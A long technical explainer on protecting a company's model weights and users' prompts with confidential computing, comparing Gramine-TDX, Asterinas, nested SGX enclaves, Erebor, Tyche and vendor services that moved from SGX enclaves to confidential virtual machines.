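Unlike Linux, Gramine-TDX passes a program's file and network requests to the host, so it needs no file systems or network stack (the code that implements protocols such as TCP/IP) of its own. It needs only three drivers, for files, network connections and the text console. All three follow virtio, a public standard for virtual devices that common hypervisors support. On the host, one helper program turns the file requests into ordinary file access and another forwards the network data over TCP/IP.

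The company's engineer does not have to build a disk image, because the guest reads Python, PyTorch and the encrypted weights straight from the host's file system. Gramine checks or decrypts these files inside the guest, following the manifest as it does in an enclave. The inference server has to encrypt its own network connections. The host can still see which files the guest opens and when, but not the contents of the encrypted ones.

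Passing on whole requests keeps the interface with the host narrow. After booting, the guest takes input from the host through five queues, three small memory regions and one interrupt. The researchers did not count interfaces that the guest only writes to, since a host that ignores those writes can stop the service but not corrupt it. At the others, Gramine-TDX applies several rules:

- It reads each control value once and keeps a private copy.
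- It rejects addresses from the host that point into private memory.
- It takes random numbers only from the processor.
- It stops if the virtual hardware differs from the one configuration it expects.

It also ignores the old type of interrupt that the Heckler attack used against Linux guests.

The paper's conclusion that an attacker has no attack surface left is too strong. The code for the checks may contain mistakes, and the system's developers assessed it themselves. Some attacks also remain possible by design. For example, the host can supply an older copy of an encrypted file after a restart, and the guest has no trusted source for the current date.

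### A chain of hashes from firmware to manifest

Gramine-TDX uses TDX's measurement registers as follows:

1. The TDX module hashes the guest's firmware into MRTD, the register for the initial memory. The firmware is TD-Shim, a minimal program written for TDX.
2. TD-Shim hashes the Gramine backend into runtime register 1 and starts it.
3. The backend hashes the manifest into runtime register 2.
4. The backend loads the library OS, which then loads the program and its libraries. Gramine checks each of these files against its hash in the manifest.

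The company can work out all three register values in advance. Registers 0 and 3 stay unused because TD-Shim allows only one configuration and the manifest contains all the application's details.

Gramine-TDX cannot start without a manifest, so its measurement always covers the files the program uses, except those the user has chosen to allow without a hash. An engineer can get the same coverage in a Linux guest by adding a verified disk, but the server also runs without one. Gramine-TDX's manifest also blocks command-line arguments and environment variables from the host by default. Otherwise the operator could, for example, start the inference server with an option that logs users' prompts.

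Gramine-TDX reuses the attestation libraries written for Gramine on SGX, so a company that already has a key server for enclaves could keep much of it and change only the measurements the server compares.

### Counting lines, megabytes and inputs

Kuvaiskii and colleagues compared their kernel with three builds of Linux. The first is the standard Ubuntu 22.04 kernel, the second is patched and configured for TDX, and the third is a smaller build configured for Firecracker, Amazon's hypervisor for very small virtual machines. The last column counts the places in the code that load data from the untrusted host while the guest is running.

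| Kernel | Lines compiled in | Size of binary | Untrusted input points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, Linux 5.19 | 2,048,000 | 68 MB | 15,628 |
| Linux 5.19 for TDX | 2,046,000 | 56 MB | 1,098 |
| Linux 6.1 for Firecracker | 1,067,000 | 27 MB | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | 1.2 MB | 177 |

Gramine-TDX has about 36 times fewer lines of code than the TDX build of Linux, a binary 47 times smaller, and 6 times fewer input points. Input points show the smallest gap, but they are the measure most relevant to a malicious host.

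Linux had already closed much of that gap without getting much smaller. The TDX build has almost as many lines as Ubuntu's standard kernel but 93% fewer input points, mainly because it switches off drivers and other features that read from the host. An operator attacking the guest through its kernel must start at one of these points, so the operator can reach only part of the 2,046,000 lines of Linux code. The rest still gives an attacker who is already inside the guest more ways to gain control of it.

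The input counts are estimates from smatch, a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns. The researchers warn that smatch may have flagged some safe code and missed some unsafe code. The patterns came from Intel's work on hardening Linux for TDX, and Intel cautions that its method does not guarantee security. The counts also don't measure how carefully the code checks each input.

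The biggest omission is the application, which the earlier line counts for library OSes also left out. If Python, PyTorch and the inference server came to an illustrative 2 million lines, the Linux guest would have about 4.05 million lines and the Gramine guest about 2.06 million, so the ratio would fall from 36 to about 2. Any other large application would also lower the ratio substantially.

Some omissions from the line counts favour Gramine-TDX and others work against it. Its 57,000 lines cover only the library OS and the backend, so they apparently exclude its built-in cryptography library and manifest parser. The table also leaves out the login service, logging service and many other programs that an Ubuntu guest runs and Gramine-TDX does without. Neither count includes the guest firmware, the TDX module or the quoting enclave.

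The smaller kernel would protect the company more from the operator than from the company's own users. A malicious operator attacks through the queues, interrupts and memory that the host controls, and Gramine-TDX exposes fewer of these. A user who sends a crafted prompt attacks the inference server, which is as large and buggy as before. The manifest would stop such an attacker from opening any program or file that it does not list, including a command shell. But the attacker could read the weights without a shell, because the compromised server already holds them.

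### Machine learning on the new kernel

The researchers tested Gramine-TDX on a server with two 56-core Xeon Platinum 8570 processors and compared it with Linux on the bare machine, an Ubuntu guest with and without TDX, and Gramine in an SGX enclave. They ran four machine-learning programs on 1 to 32 threads:

- PyTorch, classifying an image with AlexNet
- OpenVINO, Intel's inference software, running the image model ResNet-50
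- TensorFlow, running the language model BERT Large
- candle, a small framework in the Rust language, generating text with a compressed LLaMA model

The average overhead was below 10% compared with bare Linux. With more threads, overhead rose to as much as 24% for PyTorch and 87% for candle. Candle ran at about an eighth of its bare Linux speed if the 87% is lost throughput, or at a little over half if it is extra time.

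The candle result matters most to the company because candle is the only one of the four tests that generates text with a large language model. The new kernel is probably not the main cause of the slowdown, because Gramine-TDX was at least as fast on this test as the Ubuntu guest under TDX. The Ubuntu guest slowed down surprisingly on 32 threads, and the researchers were still investigating why. Chrapek and colleagues measured much lower TDX overheads for Llama 2 on one socket, with an Ubuntu guest and Intel's optimised software for PyTorch.

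The other programs ran well because, like Llama 2 in an enclave, they rarely make system calls. In UnixBench, a set of small tests of Unix systems, Gramine-TDX ran the arithmetic tests at essentially full speed, while system calls were about 35% slower. An image-processing program written in Go took 2% longer on Gramine-TDX than on bare Linux, compared with 47% longer in an SGX enclave. Go programs bypass the C library, which Gramine needs in an enclave to run system calls quickly.

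Network-heavy programs fared much worse. The web server lighttpd delivered 11 to 20% of its normal throughput for 100-byte pages and 6 to 7% for 10 KB pages. The database Redis lost 35 to 61% of its throughput, partly because of the host program that forwards connections, which slowed Redis by up to 26% even on bare Linux. An inference server would probably lose less because it spends most of its time computing. The researchers describe their network driver as naive and expect larger queues and batches to help.

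### Loading 140 GB through the file driver

The slow file driver would affect the company's server most when it loads the weights. In UnixBench's file-copy tests, Gramine-TDX reached 5% of the speed of bare Linux with chunks of 256 bytes and 1 KB, and 6% with chunks of 4 KB.

The paper prints these scores without units. If they are in kilobytes per second, the speed with 4 KB chunks was about 137 MB per second, and the loading time would be

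140 GB ÷ 137 MB per second ≈ 1,020 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

| Set-up | Copy score with 4 KB chunks | Estimated time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Linux on the bare machine | 2,214K | about 1 minute |
| Gramine in an SGX enclave | 228K | about 10 minutes |
| Gramine-TDX kernel, TDX switched off | 187K | about 12 minutes |
| Gramine-TDX | 137K | about 17 minutes |

These times are rough estimates, even if the unit is right. The benchmark copies a file, which requires both reading and writing, while loading the weights requires only reading, so the real time could be shorter. Software that loads models also usually reads in chunks much larger than 4 KB, which means fewer requests to the host. But the company's server would also have to decrypt the file, and the storage behind the host might be slower than the test machine's. The estimate for bare Linux is probably the least realistic, because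 the benchmark can copy data that is already in memory.

Most of the delay comes from the file driver rather than TDX, since the kernel is almost as slow with TDX switched off. The driver sends the host one request at a time and keeps the processor busy while it waits for each answer. A lock prevents other threads from sending requests in the meantime, so loading the weights with several threads would not help. The researchers did not consider the driver critical for performance. A rewrite could make it faster, but reviewers would have more states to check.

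The delay no longer matters once the model has loaded. In tests of the SQLite database, for example, reads took about ten times as long as on bare Linux when the data were on disk, but at most 14% longer when the data were in memory. A service that runs for weeks could accept a loading time of 17 minutes, but a company that starts extra servers whenever demand rises could not.

Gramine-TDX also takes longer to start a large guest than Ubuntu does. With 16 virtual processors, it started in 3 seconds with 1 GB of memory and 12 seconds with 64 GB, while the Ubuntu guest under TDX took 7 and 9 seconds. If the trend continues, a guest with 192 GB, enough for the weights and some working memory, would need about half a minute, which is short compared with the loading time.

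### One process, no GPU

Gramine-TDX runs a single process, which can have many threads, and does not support the system calls that create another process. PyTorch's parallel arithmetic works because it uses threads, but a Python server fails if it starts separate worker processes, for example one for each GPU or one for incoming requests. The restriction lets Gramine-TDX omit a large amount of code for sharing memory and other resources between processes. Gramine on SGX does support multiple processes, so an inference server that runs there could fail on Gramine-TDX.

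The lack of GPU support is a greater obstacle. Unlike an enclave, a Gramine-TDX guest has a protected kernel, so TDX itself does not rule out a confidential GPU. But NVIDIA's driver relies on many internal Linux kernel functions that Gramine-TDX lacks. Someone would have to rewrite the driver or add those functions to Gramine-TDX, and the driver alone would probably contain more code than all of Gramine-TDX.

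The company can then use only the processor, on which Chrapek and colleagues could not run a 70-billion-parameter model at a comfortable reading speed. Gramine-TDX could suit a smaller model with few users, such as one that classifies confidential documents, as long as it runs in one process. Its developers also suggest using it for even smaller programs, such as a virtual TPM or the tool that moves TDX guests from one server to another.

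Renting a suitable machine is also difficult. Cloud customers normally rent virtual machines, and TDX did not let them start another protected guest inside one. According to Kuvaiskii and colleagues, the only way to use Gramine-TDX in a cloud in 2024 was to rent a whole physical server. They were looking into a design like Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, in which a rented virtual machine starts a second, protected guest on the same host. SGX has an advantage because Azure already rents virtual machines in which customers can run enclaves.

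The researchers expect that Gramine-TDX would be fairly easy to port to AMD SEV, since only about 2,000 lines of its code are specific to TDX. A port would let it run on more hardware but would not remove any of its other limits.

### The project in 2026

Gramine-TDX remains a research prototype. It has its own code repository, separate from the main Gramine project, and in August 2026 Gramine still described it there as "experimental". As of September 2026, the main project's documentation covered running programs in SGX enclaves and converting Docker containers for them, but did not mention TDX.

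The main Gramine project released version 1.7 in April 2024, 1.8 in October 2024 and 1.9 in June 2025. According to Gramine's *v1.9* release notes, version 1.9 dropped support for EPID attestation and older SGX hardware, improved memory allocation and made encrypted files recoverable after a failure. None of the listed changes concerns TDX. In December 2025, version 1.9 was still the latest release, and the developers had made only two changes to the main code since June.

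Two changes in half a year is very little for a program that has to keep up with Linux and PyTorch. Mature software may need fewer changes, and SGX users can still install version 1.9 packages for current Linux distributions. But the company in the running example needs regular updates, because a new version of PyTorch may use a system call that Gramine lacks or only partly supports. Gramine-TDX has the same problem, since it inherited its system calls from the main project.

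Gramine still had seven active maintainers in July 2026, according to its *Management Team (Maintainers)* list, four affiliated with Intel and two with American universities. An earlier version of the list had an eighth, Kuvaiskii, the first author of the Gramine-TDX paper, who has since become inactive and can still review changes but no longer votes on them. Two of his co-authors, Kailun Qin and Mona Vij, remained active. A company that built a service on Gramine-TDX would probably have to maintain much of the kernel itself, whereas Linux distributors maintain the kernel of an ordinary confidential VM.

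## Occlum, Asterinas and SGX enclaves rebuilt inside virtual machines

Gramine-TDX stayed small by leaving out most of what Linux does. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company behind Occlum, has backed a new, fuller kernel called Asterinas, which is written in Rust and runs ordinary Linux programs. Ant Group develops it with two Chinese universities and Zhongguancun Laboratory. *Asterinas* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Hongliang Tian of Ant Group also co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced Occlum.

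In March 2025, Asterinas Confidential Computing, a collection of open-source projects, still listed Occlum as one of its three core projects, alongside HyperEnclave and TrustFlow. HyperEnclave is a TEE that works on more than one make of processor, so Occlum can run on hardware other than Intel's SGX chips. The March 2025 listing does not show how much new work still goes into Occlum. AntTech's *Asterinas Confidential Computing Platform*, an Ant Group article, presents the collection as an answer to the shortcomings of commercial TEEs. The Asterinas kernel is active, and its community credited 36 people with about 800 changes in version 0.18.0, released in June 2026 (Asterinas, 2026). By comparison, Gramine's developers made two changes in the second half of 2025.

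### A kernel with one unsafe part

Rust's compiler rejects code that could use memory after freeing it, and it inserts checks that stop a running program from reading past the end of an array. C does neither by default, and Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that memory errors cause 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities in system software written in C. But a kernel can't follow Rust's rules everywhere, because it has to write directly to page tables and device registers. Rust permits this in blocks marked *unsafe*, where the programmer, not the compiler, must ensure that the code is safe. In three earlier Rust kernels, 32 to 93% of the code packages contained such blocks.

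Asterinas puts all its unsafe Rust code in one framework, OSTD. Its file systems, network code and device drivers are written entirely in safe Rust and can reach the hardware only through OSTD's functions. Peng and colleagues call this design a framekernel. Everything in a framekernel shares one address space, so a file system calls a disk driver as quickly as it would in Linux. A microkernel also has a small trusted core, but it runs its services in separate processes, which slows calls between them.

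The developers gave the framework, OSTD, control of any resource that safe code could misuse to corrupt the kernel's memory. These resources include the kernel's page tables and stacks and the interrupt controller. Safe code can manage a network card or a user program's registers, because a mistake there affects only the card or the program.

Rust assumes that data do not change unexpectedly while a program is reading them, but devices can change some of the memory that drivers use. OSTD therefore makes drivers read and write such memory through functions that check the bounds of every access. The check adds 0.8 to 2.4% to the processor time of a 4 KB copy. These functions are useful in a confidential VM, where the host can change the bounce buffer at any moment. If the host reports a false packet length, the driver may still accept it, but it cannot overwrite the kernel as a result.

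### What the small trusted base covers

OSTD and the packages it depends on make up 10,571 of the kernel's 75,285 lines, or 14.0%, compared with 44 to 66% for the corresponding code in the three earlier Rust kernels. "Small TCB" in the paper's title refers to this 14%, the code that memory safety depends on, not to the share of the kernel that can read a secret.

For the company with the 140 GB of weights, the difference is large, because bugs in safe Rust can still expose the weights. The file system could write a decrypted file to an unencrypted disk, or the permission check could let the wrong user through. The trusted computing base for the weights therefore includes all 75,285 lines, along with PyTorch and the inference server. The 75,285 lines alone are still far fewer than the 2,046,000 in the Linux build for TDX, though somewhat more than the 57,000 in Gramine-TDX. These comparisons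 are rough because the counting methods differ.

The 14% has had bugs too. The researchers extended Miri, the Rust project's tool for finding invalid memory operations, to run kernel code. Their 134 tests exercised every unsafe block in OSTD's memory-management module and found several errors, including one in which two processors could modify the record of the same page at once. The developers fixed them. The tool detects an error only if a test triggers it, so the results are good evidence, but not proof, that no such errors remain in the module.

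Asterinas supported more than 210 Linux system calls in 2025, compared with about 170 for Gramine. It ran at 1.08 times the speed of Linux 5.15 on a set of small system-call tests, 1.17 times with the web server Nginx, 1.31 times with Redis and 0.85 times with the database SQLite.

These figures are of little use for predicting how a model server would perform. The tests ran in ordinary virtual machines with a single virtual processor and no TDX. Asterinas led on network tests partly because it had no congestion control, the mechanism that slows a sender down on a busy network. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also switched off two Linux features that Asterinas lacked: large memory pages, which matter for a model as big as the company's, and protections against processor flaws, which a company would want in a kernel that guards a secret.

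### Asterinas as a TDX guest

According to its documentation, Asterinas can already run as the guest kernel of a TDX virtual machine. However, the project places TDX in its second tier of platform support, for which the developers promise only that basic functionality works. Ordinary x86 machines are in the first tier, where the full test suite runs on every proposed change.

According to its project description, Asterinas supports more than 230 system calls, and its developers' priority for 2026 is to bring the kernel closer to production use in standard and confidential virtual machines. Version 0.18.0 moved toward that goal by preparing the kernel to serve as the guest for Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each group of containers inside its own confidential VM. The release added a way to share files with the host and rewrote the channel for messages between host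 and guest. Some of it was unfinished. For example, the files for limiting a container's share of the processor existed but did nothing.

Asterinas' work with Confidential Containers is also recent. Its modified copy of the software, *confidential-containers* (2026), dates from 30 April 2026. The project's instructions offer two set-ups, one for development without special hardware and one that uses TDX.

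Developers have checked over 100 popular software packages, including Firefox, on the experimental distribution that uses the Asterinas kernel. A confidential GPU would be much harder to support. As with Gramine-TDX, someone would first have to port NVIDIA's driver from Linux, and adding a large driver written in C would break the rule that everything outside OSTD is safe Rust. For now, a company could try Asterinas for a small model on the CPU, but not for one with 70 billion parameters.

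### Enclaves inside a confidential virtual machine

A company might prefer to keep its enclave and run it inside a confidential VM, so that the guest supplies the operating system and the enclave protects the program from that system. Intel's hardware does not allow this, because an SGX enclave cannot run inside a TDX guest (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *Tyche*). Several groups have therefore rebuilt SGX in software on AMD processors, which never had it.

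They use a feature of SEV-SNP called virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs). A guest can divide itself into four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and the reverse map table records what each level may do with each page. Software at level 0 sets the permissions for the other levels. If it denies a page to level 2, even a kernel running at that level cannot read it.

In NestedSGX, which Wenhao Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, a small security monitor at the most privileged level carries out the work of the SGX instructions. Kariuki, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines*, built a successor called TEEvisor. Its monitor runs at levels 0 and 1, the enclaves at level 1 and the guest's Linux kernel at level 2. A program enters an enclave as follows:

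1. The program executes the SGX instruction for entering an enclave. The AMD processor does not recognise it and raises an exception.
2. A driver in the guest kernel catches the exception, identifies the instruction and saves the program's state.
3. The driver asks for a switch to level 1.
4. The monitor at level 1 loads the enclave's saved state and starts its code.

Before running a program on NestedSGX, developers have to replace these instructions in the part of the program outside the enclave. TEEvisor needs no such changes, and Kariuki and colleagues ran unmodified copies of Gramine 1.9 and SCONE 6.0.4 on it. TEEvisor can also turn any of the guest's memory into enclave memory, while NestedSGX has to reserve a region in advance.

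The monitor also takes over attestation. The guest's launch digest covers the monitor, which generates a key pair when the guest starts. It registers the public key with the customer's key server through a normal SEV-SNP report, then uses the private key to sign statements about individual enclaves. The company can therefore check the measurement of its inference server separately from that of the operating system. A security update to an Ubuntu program would no longer change the value the company checks before releasing its key.

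### The cost of crossing levels

Entering an enclave on TEEvisor takes 9.7 microseconds and leaving takes 9.9. The switch between levels takes about half of each. NestedSGX takes 5 to 6 microseconds each way, partly because, unlike TEEvisor, it does not have to recognise the original instructions.

The delay hardly affects programs that mostly compute. A set of processor benchmarks ran 4.8% slower on average, and a test of memory bandwidth showed no loss. The speed of server programs depends heavily on how the library OS passes requests out of the enclave. Gramine normally leaves the enclave for each request, but it also has an "exitless" mode that puts requests in a shared queue for a thread outside to handle.

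| Program | SCONE | Gramine, exitless | Gramine, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | under 5% slower | about 10% slower | levels off at about 7,000 operations per second |
| Memcached | no loss | 40% slower | over 80% slower |
| MariaDB | about 12% slower | slower as threads increase | up to 50% slower |
| Nginx | no result given | 25% faster | 50% slower |

The paper mostly compares these results with SGX's simulation mode, which runs the same library OS without protection, so the table leaves out the overhead of the library OS itself. SCONE performed best, and Christof Fetzer, who co-wrote the paper, helped create SCONE.

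Kariuki and colleagues did not test a language model, and their virtual machine had only 8 GB of memory. Their measurements still allow an estimate. The monitor interrupts a running enclave 100 times a second so that the guest kernel can schedule other work. If leaving and re-entering takes about 20 microseconds, this costs

100 × 20 microseconds = 2 milliseconds per second, or 0.2%.

Adding memory to an enclave takes about 1 microsecond per 4 KB page, or about 25 microseconds if the monitor also measures the page. The company's weights fill 34 million pages, which would take about half a minute to add, or about 14 minutes to add and measure. The company would not need to measure them, because the weights arrive after attestation and have their own encryption.

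TEEvisor also offers an extended mode that goes beyond SGX. This mode separates the library OS from the program inside the enclave, so a bug in the program cannot overwrite the library OS. It can also copy a running enclave, at 93 microseconds per megabyte, by sharing pages until one copy changes them. This would help with programs that start new processes, which have always been difficult for library OSes to support. A library OS has to use the new instructions to get these benefits.

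### What a nested enclave protects

In a plain confidential VM, an attacker who finds a flaw in the guest's logging service and then another in the guest kernel can read the weights from memory. On TEEvisor, the same attacker controls the whole guest operating system but cannot read the enclave. Only the monitor, the library OS and the application have to be correct. Kariuki and colleagues added 11,500 lines to an existing open-source monitor, and their 3,000-line driver in the guest kernel does not have to be trusted.

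An attacker who takes over the inference server with a crafted request still gets the weights, because the server runs inside the enclave. The nested enclave therefore helps most when the guest runs a lot of other software, and helps less if the company strips the guest down to one server and a verified disk.

A confidential GPU would remove most of the nested enclave's benefit, because NVIDIA's driver, which holds the session keys, would run in the guest kernel, outside the enclave. The company would again have to trust that kernel with the weights, and the enclave would add almost no protection for data sent to the GPU.

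Cloud customers may also be unable to install the monitor. On Azure, Microsoft's paravisor already occupies the guest's privileged layer. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that NestedSGX needs changes to both the paravisor and the hypervisor, while Kariuki and colleagues list NestedSGX and their own system, TEEvisor, as needing no hypervisor changes. They probably disagree about what counts as a change. The TEEvisor test machine ran a special branch of Linux on the host as well as in the guest, and a customer renting a virtual machine cannot choose the host's kernel.

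### Erebor and the untrusted service

Enclaves protect a program from its surroundings but do not stop the program from leaking the data it receives. If the company's customers send medical records to its model, they have to trust that the inference server does not save the records, whether it runs in an SGX enclave, on NestedSGX or in a plain confidential VM.

Erebor also confines the server. Zhang and colleagues built it for TDX guests, without relying on privilege levels or changing the host. It splits the guest's kernel mode between a small monitor and the Linux kernel. The monitor starts first and scans the kernel before loading it, to check that it contains no instructions that control memory protection or communication with the host. The kernel must call the monitor to carry out these operations, and memory protection keys, a feature of Intel's processors, prevent it from accessing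 the monitor's memory.

The server then runs in a sandbox with a library OS derived from Gramine. It loads its files and allocates its memory before any customer data arrive. After that, the monitor kills the sandbox if it makes a system call or tries to reach the host. The prompt and the answer pass through the monitor, over an encrypted channel that ends at the customer. The monitor also pads the answer so that its length reveals nothing.

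Running a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in a sandbox with llama.cpp, a program for running language models, took 13.2% longer than in a normal TDX guest. This was the highest overhead of five workloads, and the lowest was 4.5%. The llama.cpp server also took 53% longer to initialise its memory. Several sandboxes can share one read-only copy of a model, which cut the memory for eight customers from about 36 GB to 8 GB. For the company's model, eight separate copies would take 1,120 GB and a shared copy 140 GB.

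Erebor protects the customers' prompts more than the company's weights. Zhang and colleagues assume that shared pages contain no secrets, so a compromised guest kernel might still read the weights there. The sandbox does make the weights harder for an outsider to steal, because an attacker who hijacks the server with a crafted prompt cannot open a network connection and has to carry the weights out in the answers. If each answer held at most, say, 16 KB, copying 140 GB would take about 8.5 million answers, and the company would probably notice.

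Erebor's prototype runs only on the CPU, and it disables loadable kernel modules, which is how NVIDIA normally supplies its Linux driver. It also lacks support for large pages, and its tests passed data through a debugging interface instead of a network. Even so, Erebor shows that a library OS can be useful inside a confidential VM, because something has to answer the server's system calls once the monitor has cut the sandbox off from Linux.

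### Gramine on Tyche

Tyche is a security monitor of about 10,000 lines of Rust that runs below the hypervisor. It starts before any other software and takes control of all memory. Everything else, including the cloud operator's Linux system, runs in "security domains". A domain can share part of its memory with a new domain, or transfer it and lose access. Tyche signs a statement of which memory is shared and which is exclusive, and a security chip on the machine attests to Tyche itself.

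Ghosn and colleagues ported Gramine by changing 300 of the 14,900 lines in its SGX platform layer, replacing SGX instructions with calls to Tyche. The port is small because a Gramine enclave on Tyche is still part of a Linux process, which handles files and networking as before. Gramine-TDX needed a new backend of 17,000 lines because it does not run on top of Linux. The Tyche version runs unmodified programs on machines without SGX, but it does not yet support the system call that creates new processes.

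One of their tests resembles the company's problem, except that users also distrust the company. A user rents a confidential VM on Tyche, and an enclave inside it runs llama.cpp on Gramine. The model's owner checks that the enclave has exclusive access to its memory before supplying the model, so neither the user nor the cloud operator can read the weights. The user checks that the enclave can communicate only with the user's VM, so the model's software cannot leak prompts.

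Under Tyche, the model ran about 2% slower than on bare Linux and ten times faster than in a real SGX enclave. The SGX comparison favors Tyche because the test machine, a Core i7-10700 from the last generation of Core chips with SGX, had a protected page cache of only 94 MB, while the model and its working data took about 4 GB. The researchers expect newer versions of SGX to do better.

Tyche does not encrypt memory, and its threat model excludes physical attacks. The operator's staff could read the weights by tapping the memory modules, an attack that SGX and confidential VMs are meant to prevent. The operator must also agree to run Tyche beneath its own hypervisor. Ghosn and colleagues leave secure GPU access to future work.

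### SCONE and Confidential Containers

SCONE no longer depends on SGX hardware either. An unmodified copy ran on TEEvisor, and in the *EnclaveX* tests a version ran directly inside a confidential VM with an H200 GPU. The second setup is more useful for a large model because the GPU is available, but it has no enclave, so the guest kernel is again part of the trusted computing base.

Confidential Containers supported both enclaves and confidential virtual machines early on, but its enclave support started behind. *Release v0.2.0* (2022) added the project's first SGX support through a component called enclave-cc. The release notes list TDX and AMD SEV as tested with attestation, and SGX as untested or only partly supported. Asterinas's documentation for its own version describes Confidential Containers simply as a container system built on virtual machines.

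Red Hat's commercial version takes the same approach. The company offers confidential containers for production use in its OpenShift service on Azure, but supports TDX and SEV-SNP on customers' own servers only as a technology preview.

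## AI services that chose confidential virtual machines

Microsoft, Edgeless Systems and Phala built software for SGX enclaves and later put AI services on confidential VMs. Microsoft wanted to use GPUs, Edgeless Systems wanted an easier way to run existing software, and Phala first cited the use of GPUs and later an attack on SGX.

### Microsoft

In August 2020, Microsoft set up a repository for an SGX version of ONNX Runtime, its program for running trained models, so that Azure customers could serve models from enclaves. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, with its last change in December 2022.

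In *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud*, Microsoft wrote that Azure's SGX enclaves and AMD SEV-SNP confidential VMs were "limited to using CPUs", which was a problem for AI workloads that depend on GPUs. Microsoft was by then privately previewing confidential VMs with up to four NVIDIA A100 GPUs of 80 GB each. Four A100s could hold the 140 GB of weights, but the A100 offered only partial protection.

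A preview with the H100 followed in November 2023, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2023), a trade publication. Microsoft called secure use of GPUs a "key ingredient" that AI customers had been missing, and said it had worked on this with NVIDIA for three years. That work probably began around 2020, when Microsoft was also moving ONNX Runtime into enclaves. Microsoft seems to have pursued both approaches at once and continued with the one that could use a GPU.

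*Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, posted in September 2024 by Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, announced an upcoming preview of a complete AI service. Customers send encrypted prompts to models that Microsoft runs on H100 GPUs in SEV-SNP virtual machines. Customers could already build such a server, but Microsoft wrote that most developers prefer to call a ready-made model over the internet. The service runs containers under Kubernetes, the usual software for managing them in a data centre, whereas the earlier enclave version was a special port of one inference program.

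### Edgeless Systems

Felix Schuster, who had worked on Azure's confidential computing at Microsoft Research, founded the German company Edgeless Systems in 2019. Its early products were built for SGX. EGo compiles Go programs to run in an enclave, and MarbleRun manages groups of enclaves, including those using Gramine or Occlum. Bosch used EGo and Edgeless's enclave database in an AI pipeline for its autonomous driving work.

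In *Confidential computing* (2022), Edgeless Systems recommended enclaves for customers who needed the smallest possible attack surface, and confidential VMs for complex programs that were hard to port. The company expected confidential VMs to become the main way of securing existing programs, which could run in them unchanged. It also noted that a library OS often requires recompilation and may not cover every case. Availability mattered too, since in 2022 only Azure and some smaller clouds offered SGX, while both Azure and Google offered confidential VMs.

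Edgeless Systems then built an AI service, Continuum, on confidential VMs. According to its documentation, the service owner supplies the inference code in a container, which runs in gVisor, a sandbox with its own small kernel in user space. gVisor answers the program's system calls and blocks its network traffic. Like a library OS, it does work that Linux would otherwise do, but Edgeless Systems uses it to stop the inference server from leaking users' prompts.

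Edgeless Systems chose confidential VMs for its AI service, Privatemode, but kept SGX enclaves for developers who write programs for them. Its product list includes Privatemode alongside the SGX tools EGo and MarbleRun, and it updated the public code for Privatemode and MarbleRun within a month of each other in early 2025.

### Phala

Phala runs a computing network for blockchain applications, and outside operators once contributed SGX machines to it. Phala's *Beyond SGX* (2024) explained that AI needed more powerful hardware than a processor's TEE could offer. The company planned to combine H100 GPUs with TDX or SEV, for example to run Llama 3 in PyTorch. It launched its GPU service in July 2025.

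The underlying software is dstack, which Phala developed with outside contributors. A developer describes the containers in a docker-compose file, and dstack runs them in a TDX guest. Developers who already use Docker can often reuse an existing file, whereas Gramine requires them to write a manifest.

On 30 September 2025, Phala (2025) announced that it was shutting down all its SGX machines because of an attack called WireTap. Researchers had used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of a server with DDR4 memory. They extracted the key that signs SGX attestations, which would let an attacker make a fake enclave look genuine.

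Phala had launched its GPU service two months before the announcement, so the WireTap attack could not have caused its move to confidential VMs for AI. Phala also said that its use of SGX was already minimal. The attack gave Phala a reason to end its remaining use of SGX.

WireTap is also a weak reason to prefer TDX. Phala pointed out that TDX runs on servers with DDR5 memory, which the researchers had not attacked, but newer SGX servers use DDR5 too. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats physical weakness as a problem of TEEs in general. A TDX guest also normally depends on an SGX enclave to sign its attestation.

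### What kind of evidence this is

These accounts come from vendors that were selling the replacement when they gave their reasons. Nobody has published a count of AI services by type of TEE. Companies that tried Gramine and gave up, or that still use it without trouble, have little reason to announce it.

The cases are also better evidence about SGX than about library OSes, because Microsoft's port used a development kit and EGo is itself a development kit. The closest link to Gramine and Occlum is MarbleRun, which Edgeless Systems still offers. A library OS would have reduced Microsoft's porting work, but the enclaves still could not have used a confidential GPU.

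Other specialists give similar explanations. Drean (2025) wrote in *How Does Tinfoil Compare to Apple Private Cloud Compute?* that SGX gave programmers no system calls or C library and failed to spread widely despite Gramine and similar projects. His company, Tinfoil, sells private AI on confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. A keynote at the 2025 SysTEX workshop for TEE researchers cited poor support for existing programs, side channels and a 92 MB memory limit. New server chips no longer had that limit by 2021, so it can explain early decisions but not recent ones.

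Some vendor claims are wrong or exaggerated. Drean wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt their memory, but the H100 does not. In Microsoft's announcement that its H100 machines were generally available, an AMD vice-president called them "the industry's first offering of a confidential AI service", although Microsoft had published its enclave version of ONNX Runtime four years earlier.

Most of these services also protect a different secret from the model weights in the running example. Microsoft and Edgeless Systems designed theirs to keep customers' prompts from the operator. In Microsoft's service, the key server releases keys that decrypt prompts, not weights. The company with the 140 GB of weights can copy how these services build their guests, but the services' use of confidential VMs does not show that a confidential VM is the best place for weights.

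### Model developers and their own weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a design aimed at weights as well as prompts. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) divides the work as follows:

1. Anthropic stores the weights encrypted.
2. Most of the inference server runs outside the trusted environment, where engineers can change it often.
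3. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine. It decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model.
4. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and several engineers must review each one first.
5. A key server releases the decryption keys after it checks measurements of the loader's machine, which a TPM recorded while the machine started.

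This resembles the split programs Intel designed SGX for. Splitting is more practical here than for a model running on a CPU, because the accelerator does the large multiplications and the trusted program can be small.

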